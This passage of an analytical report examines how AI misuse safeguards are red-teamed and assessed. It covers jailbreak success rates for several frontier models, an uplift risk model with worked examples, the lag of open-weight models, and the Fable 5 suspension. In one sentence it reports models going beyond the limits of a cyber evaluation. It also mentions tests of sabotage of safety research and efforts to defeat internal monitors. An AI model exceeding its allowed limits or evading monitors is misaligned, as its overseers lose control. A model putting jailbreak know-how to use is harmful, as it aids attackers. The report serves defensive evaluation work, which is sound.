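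OpenAI had already added to its defences for this model. The two larger versions, Sol and Terra, had classifiers that read the model's internal activations and could pause a reply while another system checked it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks it had found through automated red teaming. On OpenAI's set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material and 80.6% of high-risk cyber material. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the higher figure for biology fits the institute's finding that biology is among the best-defended subjects.

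### The newest models

Recent system cards often mention the institute for other kinds of test. The GPT-5.6 card describes the institute's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research and whether monitors could detect misbehaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists the institute as a tester of the model's ability to attack simulated networks. In July 2026 the institute described its efforts to defeat the monitors that companies use internally to watch their own models. None of this work measures how well a safeguard stops a malicious user.

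GPT-6 Astra illustrates why the distinction is important. It was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the higher of two thresholds in its safety framework, so its safeguards matter more than those of earlier models. OpenAI's system card reports the institute's findings on whether Astra would take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The card's section on testing safeguards against jailbreaks names SecureBio and describes work by four private red-teaming organisations. The institute may have tested these safeguards without either side publishing the result.

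The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI also assessed how much of its ability the model kept. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company introduced measures against them. Astra's safeguards could therefore be broken, even though they have the best published result of OpenAI's models so far.

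OpenAI's figures give some evidence that attacks suddenly became much harder after GPT-5.6. On a fixed set of known cyber jailbreaks, Astra resisted 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On jailbreaks for high-risk biology, the figure rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. But the published red-team results for the two models come from different testers, who may have had different access and used different criteria. The private testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, while the institute in 2025 could read the monitor's reasoning. A fair comparison would need the same team to attack both models with the same access.

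Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 have a similar problem, because they are the company's own results and don't show how long the institute's team would have needed to jailbreak the model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports more than 1,000 hours of red teaming and a handful of successful jailbreaks. In an automated test, the attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again after being blocked. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the released system on more complex and realistic ones.

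UK AISI may add to these findings through its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft, which includes safeguard testing, but its list of posts up to late October contains no results from that agreement. The institute also had a serious problem of its own that summer. OpenAI describes a cyber evaluation, begun on 25 July, in which models went beyond the limits of the test. This may have affected what the institute could test afterwards.

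### How far the tests can be compared

Only further testing can show how well a developer's repairs work, so the table lists what each developer or the institute has published about the effort involved and about testing after the repair.

| Safeguards tested | Expert time published | Universal jailbreaks | Testing after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | None | More than one, found jointly with CAISI | Testing continued, but with no published figure for the latest version |
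| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | None | Seven in four rounds | Repeated during the four rounds, with more planned after the last patches |
| GPT-5.5, cyber, 2026 | Six hours | One | The institute could not verify the final version. |
| GPT-5.6, cyber, 2026 | "Hours" for some | Found in every round | OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them. |

The testers succeeded, so a shortage of time doesn't undermine the main result, but it does limit what anyone can conclude about the jailbreaks they didn't find. They found something in every round on GPT-5.6, which suggests that more universal jailbreaks remained when testing ended. If developers published the hours needed in each round, outsiders could see whether the repairs made the next jailbreak take longer to find. The total number of vulnerabilities can't show this, because a long list may mean weak safeguards or a thorough team.

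The available hour counts also aren't directly comparable. Privileged access shortens the search for weaknesses, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures in ChatGPT agent would have been much harder to find without it. Starting from a public weakness, as with the older system in the Trends Report, also shortens the search. The published accounts don't contain enough detail to adjust for either factor with confidence.

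Selection bias is harder to correct for. The work is voluntary, and companies that open their safeguards to a government red team may well take safeguards more seriously than companies that don't. Systems outside the programme could easily be weaker than the published results suggest. The institute says its Trends Report is meant to illustrate broad patterns, not to compare particular developers, so it leaves out their names. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents customers from using the report to choose the safer product.

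Keeping the attacks themselves secret is easier to justify. In the New York Times article, a journalist describes the red team using an automated attack to get a recipe for a lethal mixture, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Publishing the method would have been irresponsible. Publishing the hours spent, the number of requests and the result of a retest would help an attacker much less, and readers need those details most to judge the safeguards.

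### Open-weight models

All the systems named above run on their developers' computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't patch downloaded copies. This is why the institute needed only about 20 minutes to get past the safeguards in the Trends Report's open-weight example.

The AI Security Institute argues that good safeguards on the most capable models delay misuse, even if they can't prevent all of it. The delay, which some researchers call an adaptation buffer, gives governments and companies time to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap and widely available. Its length depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to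 seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. For hacking, then, a developer that makes its model very hard to jailbreak may give the rest of the world about half a year to prepare.

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that a user can't simply switch off. In October 2026, the institute published a test of this method on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, not chatbots. It found that filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others largely intact. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Anyone who has downloaded the model can do this in private, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how much data, skill and computing power the retraining takes.

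## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A red-team test usually measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. In the institute's comparison, for example, an expert needed seven hours to jailbreak the newer system. Whether that is long enough depends on how much an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards and how long the attacker will keep trying. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* answers this question with an uplift model, which is a set of four equations for estimating uplift. Uplift is the added risk of harm from deploying an AI model, compared with not deploying it.

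Developers do not always need the equations. If getting an answer past the safeguards takes a day and the answer saves only an hour, specialists can see without calculating that attackers gain nothing from the assistant. The calculation is for less obvious cases. UK AISI describes it as one way to connect safeguard tests with decisions about release, and accepts that there are others.

### The quantities and the equations

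The developer compares three situations: the assistant is unavailable, available without safeguards, or available with them. The risk in each is the expected damage per year along one route to harm. The calculation needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of misuse attempts per year | Specialists in the harm |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Specialists |
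| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time *t* that attackers will invest in an attempt | Specialists |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the assistant | Specialists |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same probability with the unsafeguarded assistant | Specialists, using tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the unsafeguarded assistant | Specialists, using the same tests |
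| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red team's evasion cost curves |

To find the risk without the assistant, the developer weights the probability of success at each length by the share of attempts that last that long, adds up the results, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage:

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral covers all lengths from zero upwards. The risk with the safeguarded assistant has the same form, with *p*₂(*t*) as the probability of success:

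*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift is the difference between them:

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

The paper's equation for *R*₀ (its equation 2) has a misprint. It uses the unsafeguarded curve, *p*₁, but the paper's definitions call for the no-assistant curve, *p*₀, which the equation above uses. As printed, equation 2 would make the risk without the assistant equal to the risk with an unsafeguarded one, and no safeguarded assistant could have a positive uplift.

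Nobody measures *p*₂ directly. The developer gets it by shifting the unsafeguarded curve in time:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, a novice gets through *r* requests in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) days longer, but once they are done, the novice has the same chance of success as without safeguards. Safeguards therefore reduce risk in this calculation only by slowing novices down, so more of them run out of time or patience before they succeed.

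### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Damage per success is 1, so the risk is the expected number of successes per year. There are ten attempts a year, of which 60% last 20 days, 30% last 60 days and 10% last 120 days. Each day spent on an attempt adds 0.05 percentage points to its probability of success without the assistant, and 0.2 points with three requests a day to the unsafeguarded assistant.

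The average attempt lasts 42 days. Because the probability rises in proportion to time, the risk without the assistant is 10 × 0.05% × 42, or 0.21. With the unsafeguarded assistant it is 10 × 0.2% × 42, or 0.84.

If safeguards add a third of a day to each request, three requests take two days instead of one, so an attempt achieves only what it would have achieved in half the time without safeguards. The risk falls to 0.42 and the uplift is 0.21. If safeguards add a full day to each request, three requests take four days, the risk falls to 0.21 and the uplift is zero.

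The break-even point is one day because a request saves the novice one day of work. The work behind one request takes a third of a day with the unsafeguarded assistant and four times as long, or one and a third days, without it. Once evading the safeguards takes a day per request, the novice can do the work just as quickly by other means.

A universal jailbreak changes the calculation because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it takes ten days and later requests need no further work, the average attempt has 32 useful days left, and the risk is 0.64. The table shows how much each group of attempts contributes.

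| Situation | Six 20-day attempts | Three 60-day attempts | One 120-day attempt | Risk | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | – |
| No safeguards | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| A third of a day per request | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| One day per request | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreak after 10 days | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

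In a 20-day attempt, the jailbreak and the third-of-a-day delays each take up ten days. In a 120-day attempt, the jailbreak still takes ten days, but the other safeguards take up 60. Universal jailbreaks therefore help persistent attackers most. Ten days may also overestimate how long the jailbreak takes. If the novice needed only one working day, about as long as the institute's expert took, the risk would be 0.82 and the safeguards would have achieved almost nothing.

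When evasion takes very long, the equations can give a negative uplift. At two days per request, the risk is 0.12 and the uplift is −0.09, which implies that releasing the assistant reduced the risk. But a real novice would just stop using the assistant. The developer should therefore not let *p*₂ fall below *p*₀, although the published equations don't include this floor.

### Using results from several testers

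The two testers in the earlier example of evasion curves had very different results, and the uplift model shows how much this matters. Counting bans, Tester A needed 54 hours to get a first answer and half an hour for each one after that, while Tester B needed 11 hours for every answer. This example assumes that attackers work eight hours a day and that both trends continue. The second assumption is a big one, because a 60-day attempt by Tester A would include more than 100 requests.

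If every attacker were like Tester A, the risk would be about 0.59 and the uplift 0.38. If every attacker were like Tester B, the uplift would be zero, because Tester B's 11 hours is more than the working day that each answer saves. If half the attackers were like each tester, the uplift would be about 0.19. But if the developer averaged the two testers' times before doing the calculation, it would get an uplift of only about 0.03. The developer should therefore calculate the risk for each tester and then average the risks.

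### The six assumptions

The example safety case lists six assumptions behind the model and states that the developer can make all of them conservative. Some of them look harder to make conservative than the paper suggests.

| Assumption | If it is wrong, the estimated uplift is probably |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. | Too low |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, with an even spread over time. | Too low if the assistant attracts attackers, too high if the safeguards discourage them |
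| 3. Attempts are independent. | Too low if attackers share jailbreaks |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. | Too low if it makes successes more damaging, too high if it also helps defenders |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. | Too low |
| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more. | Too low if the assumed number is too high or if extra requests do help |

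Many people may give up before the two-week minimum. Suppose 100 people a year each spend five days on an attempt, and the daily probabilities in the example apply to them too. With safeguards that add a third of a day to each request, the assistant adds 0.25 expected successes among these people, more than the 0.21 it adds among the ten attempts the developer counted. A developer can include these people by lowering the minimum, if it can estimate how many there are.

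The number of attempts is unlikely to stay fixed if the assistant makes the harm much easier. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, and finds that the group with a reason to acquire it grows steadily as the cost falls. The same reasoning probably applies to people considering misuse. If the assistant with third-of-a-day safeguards raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the risk would be 0.63 and the true uplift 0.42, twice the original estimate.

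The developer can't fix this just by entering 15 for *a*, because that also raises the estimated risk without the assistant, and the calculated uplift would be only 0.315. The developer needs separate numbers of attempts with and without the assistant. The assumption that attempts are evenly spread matters mainly after a jailbreak becomes public, when a year's attempts might come within a few weeks.

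If the developer has the right probability for each attempt, the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, though successes may cluster if they aren't. But sharing jailbreaks changes the probabilities. If the first attacker spends ten days finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online before the other nine begin, the uplift rises from 0.43 to 0.61.

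The fourth assumption rules out cases where the assistant helps an attacker do more damage, for example by reaching more targets. The developer could allow for this by using a higher *D* for attempts that involve the assistant. The risk estimate can also be too high, since the assistant may help a hospital find the flaw an attacker needs.

Assumption 5 makes attackers less sensible than they are likely to be. Suppose half of all requests get through immediately and the other half take two days each. The average is one day, so the model gives an uplift of zero. A sensible attacker would use the assistant only for the requests that get through immediately and do the rest of the work without it. The risk would then be about 0.34 and the uplift 0.13. To account for this, the developer has to know which requests are easy to get answered, as well as how many.

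To be cautious, the paper recommends an upper bound for the number of requests per day. A high number is the cautious choice when the developer tests patching, because the red team gets more answers before each patch. In the time-shift equation it has the opposite effect, because the attacker must evade the safeguards more often to make the same progress. With safeguards that take a third of a day to evade, the uplift in the example is 0.21 at three requests a day (*Q* = 3). If everything else stayed the same, it would be 0.07 at six requests a day and 0.42 at one. A developer that wants to err on the safe side should use a high rate for testing patches and a low one in this equation.

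The claim that extra requests bring little benefit is also doubtful for AI agents, which can work through a long list of tasks in one day. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might then get most of the help before anyone could respond.

Most of these errors make the estimate too low, but the rules for the red team make it too high because they give testers advantages that a real novice wouldn't have. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out, so developers have to examine each one in their own case.

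### Quick harms and expert attackers

The model works best for long projects with many requests. Suppose a harm needs only six answers, which the attacker can't get elsewhere. At three requests a day, the attacker would need two days without safeguards. Even safeguards that add a full day per request would extend this to only eight days. The attack would end before it met the definition of an attempt, and well before the end of the month the developer allows itself for repairs. The example safety case leaves such harms to future work.

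Some hacking already looks like this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model analyzed security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. It identified the flaws they repaired and built attacks on six recent releases. The attack let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer, and the model could carry it out by itself for $1,000 of computing.

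The novice's budget of $30,000 would pay for about 30 such attacks. The attacker would spend mostly money, which a risk model that counts only the attacker's time would leave out. The experiment used an open-weight model, so it provides little evidence about how well a closed model's safeguards work, but it is strong evidence that a hacking project doesn't have to take two weeks of anyone's time.

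Nearly every estimate has to be made separately for expert attackers. They are more likely to succeed without the assistant, which can make the uplift smaller, but they can also make better use of its answers and may do more damage when they succeed. Suppose one expert team a year has a 20% chance of success without an assistant and a 30% chance with one that has no safeguards, and would do ten times as much damage as a novice. If one successful novice attack does 1 unit of damage, the assistant adds 1.0 units of expected damage from this team, compared with 0.63 from all ten novices.

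Such a team could also get past the safeguards faster than the red team did. If the team spent a year on its work, ten days looking for a jailbreak would make little difference.

In its tests of fraud, UK AISI used three attacker profiles: people with no technical background, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models and graded whether the answers could be used directly in a fraud. A developer could likewise run the uplift model separately for each kind of attacker and add up the results. The main difficulty would be finding specialists willing to give a figure for how often organised groups attempt the harm.

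### Uncertain inputs and false alarms

The example safety case calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that such a model is still generally better than none. Some of the parameters concern events that have rarely or never happened, so even specialists have little evidence for estimating them.

If the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times higher or lower than the best estimate, the errors multiply, and an uplift estimated at 0.21 could be anything from about 0.02 to 1.9. A developer with a threshold of 0.5 couldn't say with confidence whether the assistant was above or below it.

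The share of the added risk that the safeguards remove is more reliable, since *a* and *D* cancel out. In the example, safeguards that delay attackers by a third of a day per request remove two thirds of the added risk, whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. With the ten-day universal jailbreak, they remove only about a third. This share depends on the probability curves and on how long attackers persist. It is useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, but it can't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

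Choosing cautious values is the usual response to uncertainty, but doing so for every input can produce a very misleading estimate. If the developer doubles the number of attempts, doubles the damage and halves the effort needed to evade the safeguards, each change seems modest, but together they raise the estimated uplift from 0.21 to 1.4. The developer might then withdraw an assistant that was well within its threshold.

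This is the "crying wolf" the paper warns about, and repeated false alarms could also make staff slower to act on a real one. It is better to calculate a central estimate along with the cautious one and show which inputs account for the difference. If one input accounts for most of it, the developer can study that input next.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise AI safety evaluations for relying on static benchmarks, outside annotators and red teams. They argue that researchers should study people to measure how much a frontier model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools allow. Such experiments could directly estimate parts of *p*₀ and *p*₁, which the hypothetical developer gets from specialists' judgement and tests of the assistant. They would be most useful for short tasks. No researcher can ethically let participants complete a dangerous project,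 and following novices for 120 days would be very expensive, so the developer would still have to extrapolate.

### Choosing the baseline

Probably the most difficult question about uplift is what attackers would use if the assistant weren't available. In the example, if the daily probability of success without the assistant were 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the baseline risk would be 0.42 and the uplift with third-of-a-day safeguards would be zero, even though neither the assistant nor its safeguards had changed.

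UK AISI's fraud tests compared models with basic web search. This baseline is fairly stable and easy to test, but it may no longer match what attackers have. The example safety case instead uses the level of risk that would exist if the developer didn't deploy the assistant. This seems to include help from any other AI model an attacker can already get. Open-weight models are the most important of these because no developer can withdraw them.

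Suppose someone publishes an open-weight model that is as capable as the assistant and has safeguards that attackers can easily remove. The baseline rises to 0.84, so the assistant's uplift is zero even if the assistant has no safeguards. That may be the correct estimate of what one more release would add, but the overall risk is now four times what it was.

Developers can also use this result to excuse releasing models without safeguards. If two companies plan to release equally capable models this way, each can argue that attackers will have the other's model anyway, so its own adds no risk. Together, the two releases would raise the risk from 0.21 to 0.84. A developer should therefore publish the total risk as well as the uplift, and shouldn't count a rival's planned release as part of the baseline. It should also date the baseline, which can become outdated within months.

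### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimates from two kinds of test that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and finding flaws in websites. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

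AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence, partly because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

A novice with a modest budget could realistically use the models as substitutes. A long network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

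The lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards are useful, even if nobody finds a way through them. In the example, safeguards that add a third of a day to each request reduce expected successes per year from 0.84 to 0.42, preventing 0.42. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months and attackers switch to it at once, the safeguards will have prevented only about 0.14. If it appears after seven months, they will have prevented about 0.25. With a lag of ten months, the upper end of the institute's estimate for most of 2025, they would have prevented 0.35.

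Later results are mixed on whether the gap is still shrinking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading closed models. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

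Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete this attack in April, so Kimi K3, released three months later, lagged by about three months in date of first success. The lag in reliability was longer, since the two best closed models in earlier tests had succeeded six and seven times out of ten. The date of first success may matter more to an attacker who can tolerate nine failures.

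Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This lag is towards the upper end of the institute's range, but the index combines different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

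Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but their result for GLM-5.3 is consistent with the British and American governments' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

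A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had stronger security than the earlier one and no planted way in. If open-weight models take longer to match this jump than they took to match earlier ones, safeguards on the newest closed models will be worth more than the July estimate implies.

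A developer needs a different estimate for harms other than hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. A general index may be a poor guide to biology if developers filter the training data of their open-weight models.

Once an equivalent open-weight model is available, improving a developer's own safeguards does little to reduce the total risk, but the developer can still help reduce the damage or the attackers' chance of success. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability helps only if someone fixes it, but a fix protects against attackers whichever model they use. If such work halved every attempt's chance of success, the risk in the example would fall from 0.84 to 0.42, the same reduction that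 the third-of-a-day safeguards achieved when no other model could replace the assistant.

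## Reassessing the safeguards after release

When uplift is estimated before release, relatively few people have tried to break the safeguards. In step 4 of the Principles, UK AISI recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because safeguards that meet the requirements at release may not meet them later.

### Why a launch result expires

Safeguards need to be reassessed after release mainly because many more people can attack a released model. Suppose one person in a thousand would find a particular universal jailbreak in a single session. A red team that runs 60 sessions has about a 94% chance of missing it. If 10,000 users each try for one session after release, about ten of them will find it, and only one has to post it online. As *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* points out, the people who share jailbreaks may not intend any harm, but a novice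 who does can copy their work.

The safeguards also change, because the hypothetical developer updates its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours. The version that the red team attacked is therefore replaced a day after release. Retraining can weaken a classifier against attacks it used to block, though most updates are presumably improvements.

Changes outside the company also matter. UK AISI notes that the steps toward harm that don't involve AI may become easier. If criminals start selling a better malware kit, for example, a novice needs fewer answers from the assistant, so the same safeguards prevent less harm.

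### When to test again

UK AISI's summary of step 4 sets no interval between assessments and doesn't list events that should prompt an extra one. The example safety case recommends continuous testing. A developer that tests at intervals instead can work out how far apart the tests may be:

gap between tests + length of a test + time to respond < time from a new jailbreak until risk passes the threshold

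If a new jailbreak would push risk past the threshold after three months, a test takes two weeks and a response takes a month, then tests can be up to about six weeks apart. Quarterly testing would be too slow, and six-week gaps are short enough only if the next test finds the jailbreak.

For extra assessments, the institute's own practice is a useful guide. UK AISI tests models again after significant changes to a released system and after outside developments, such as a new agent framework or a new way around safeguards. A developer could turn this into a plan like the following:

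| Event | Why the old result may not hold | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or loosens a classifier. | It may miss attacks that it used to block. | Run the old jailbreaks and the harmless requests, then have a red team look for new weaknesses. |
| The developer gives the model new tools. | A jailbreak may now produce harmful actions as well as answers. | Red-team the whole system. |
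| Someone publishes a jailbreak. | Novices no longer have to find one. | Test the jailbreak and edited versions of it. |
| Researchers publish a new attack method. | Earlier testers didn't try it. | Repeat the automated and human attacks with the new method. |
| An equally capable model appears with weaker safeguards. | Attackers can get the same help elsewhere. | Recalculate the uplift and the total risk. |

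Under Step 4, developers should also improve their testing methods as best practice develops. Changing the methods makes results harder to compare over time. If a developer adopts a stronger attack in the same month that it retrains a classifier, and more attacks succeed, it can't tell whether the safeguards became weaker or the test became better. Running the old and new methods on the same version of the safeguards would separate the two effects. For the risk estimate, the developer should use whichever method defeats the safeguards more easily.

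### The three policies

The hypothetical developer in the example safety case follows three policies:

1. **Test before release.** It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, T.
2. **Keep testing while people are using the assistant.** The red team can spend months looking for jailbreaks, and it can also use any that other people publish or sell. A bounty programme can do some of this work.
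3. **Correct a dangerous deployment within one month.** If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

The red team's work becomes less informative if the developer trains the safeguards on everything the team tries, because the safeguards may become good at stopping that team in particular. The hypothetical developer therefore trains on the team's attacks only through its normal patching process.

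Under the third policy, the developer forecasts how high the risk could be in a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and this forecast has to stay below T. The argument therefore allows for the safeguards failing, provided that serious harm would take more than a month to follow.

The paper is inconsistent about when the month begins. In its outline, the developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold. In the full argument, the month starts only once the developer finds risk above the threshold, so the assistant could remain too dangerous for weeks without anyone breaking the policy. A developer that adapts the example should use the outline's wording.

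The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the paper says developers should respond faster where they can. It also suggests running drills before release in which staff respond to an emerging risk. A drill would be a good way to find out whether a month is realistic.

### Simulating a sudden failure

To find out how much time the developer would have, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* simulates a deployment in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and nobody manages to repair the safeguards:

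1. The simulation gives each misuse attempt a random starting date.
2. On a chosen day, the jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards.
3. Until that day, each attempt's probability of success follows the slower curve for the safeguarded assistant. The simulation then finds the point on the unsafeguarded curve with the same probability, and the attempt continues from there at the faster rate.
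4. For each day, the simulation combines the probability of success with the probability that the attacker has not yet given up.
5. The researchers run it many times and convert the combined results into a yearly rate of harm.

(The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix counts the progress from before the jailbreak twice. A developer that copies it should remove the extra term, or the estimated risk will be too high.)

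In the paper's example, risk is steady before the jailbreak, then climbs and settles at a higher level. It takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices the problem within two months.

The three-month figure depends heavily on how the probability of success grows during an attempt. In the earlier worked example, each day adds the same amount to that probability from the first day. If safeguards that add a third of a day to each request suddenly failed, the expected number of successes per year would double from 0.42 to 0.84 that same day, leaving the developer no time if the threshold were 0.5.

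A delay arises when attackers have to do a lot of work before they have a real chance of success. Suppose success takes 90 days of work with an unsafeguarded assistant, safeguards halve the pace, and everyone gives up after 120 days. Nobody succeeds while the safeguards hold. If they fail, someone who starts that day needs 90 days. But an attacker already 60 days into a project has done the equivalent of 30 days' work and can finish in another 60. A developer that considered only new attackers would overestimate the delay by a month.

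### When a month is too long

Harms that take only days are the most serious problem for this approach. While the safeguards are down, the attacker in the earlier example who needs only six answers could repeat the attack every two days, or 15 times in the month. A partial solution would be to keep a much stricter classifier setting ready and switch to it within hours of a credible report, while staff work on a narrower repair. This would inconvenience many legitimate users, and it wouldn't prevent the first attack if nobody had reported the jailbreak by then.

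The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm or when they start. A public jailbreak would probably violate both this assumption and the similar one in the uplift model. More attempts would not make any single project faster, but they would raise the total risk and could make it pass the threshold sooner.

The three months begin when a jailbreak appears, even if the developer does not know about it. If a small group keeps the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, the developer has about three weeks left. Developers therefore look for jailbreaks outside their own systems. In May 2025, Anthropic said it paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and leaked login details. It had also prepared several rapid responses with different trade-offs.

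### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the clearest recent case of withdrawal and repair. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

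Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

This case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly and repair a known weakness in less than a month. The conditions were favourable, though, because Anthropic had a report of the technique and nobody could use it on Fable 5 while the model was unavailable. The case is weak evidence about how long repairing a universal jailbreak would take, or whether a company would withdraw a popular model without a government order. It also shows a practical use for access safeguards, since better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving some users.

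The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it does not measure how well the safeguards would resist a different one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

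Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. But if its comparison is right, the uplift was close to zero, and the hypothetical developer's third policy would not have required any correction. The government responded far more strongly than the policy would have required.

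### Deciding how urgent a jailbreak is

To make such disagreements less likely, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's early draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, and four scores determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
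- how easily an attacker can obtain it

The total sets a level that assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0 regardless of its other qualities.

Levels can change after the first assessment. A technique may get the lowest obtainability score while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the highest once it is public. A developer therefore has to rescore old jailbreaks when they leak, even if the model has not changed.

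Anthropic promises to begin putting preliminary measures in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. But its example of a jailbreak this severe is one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. By then the hypothetical developer would have failed to follow its policy of acting before the risk passes the threshold. The announcement also sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

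The think tank CNAS (2026) recommended in June that the US government set up its own process to receive reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and decide how to respond. It also proposed monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

### Loosening a safeguard

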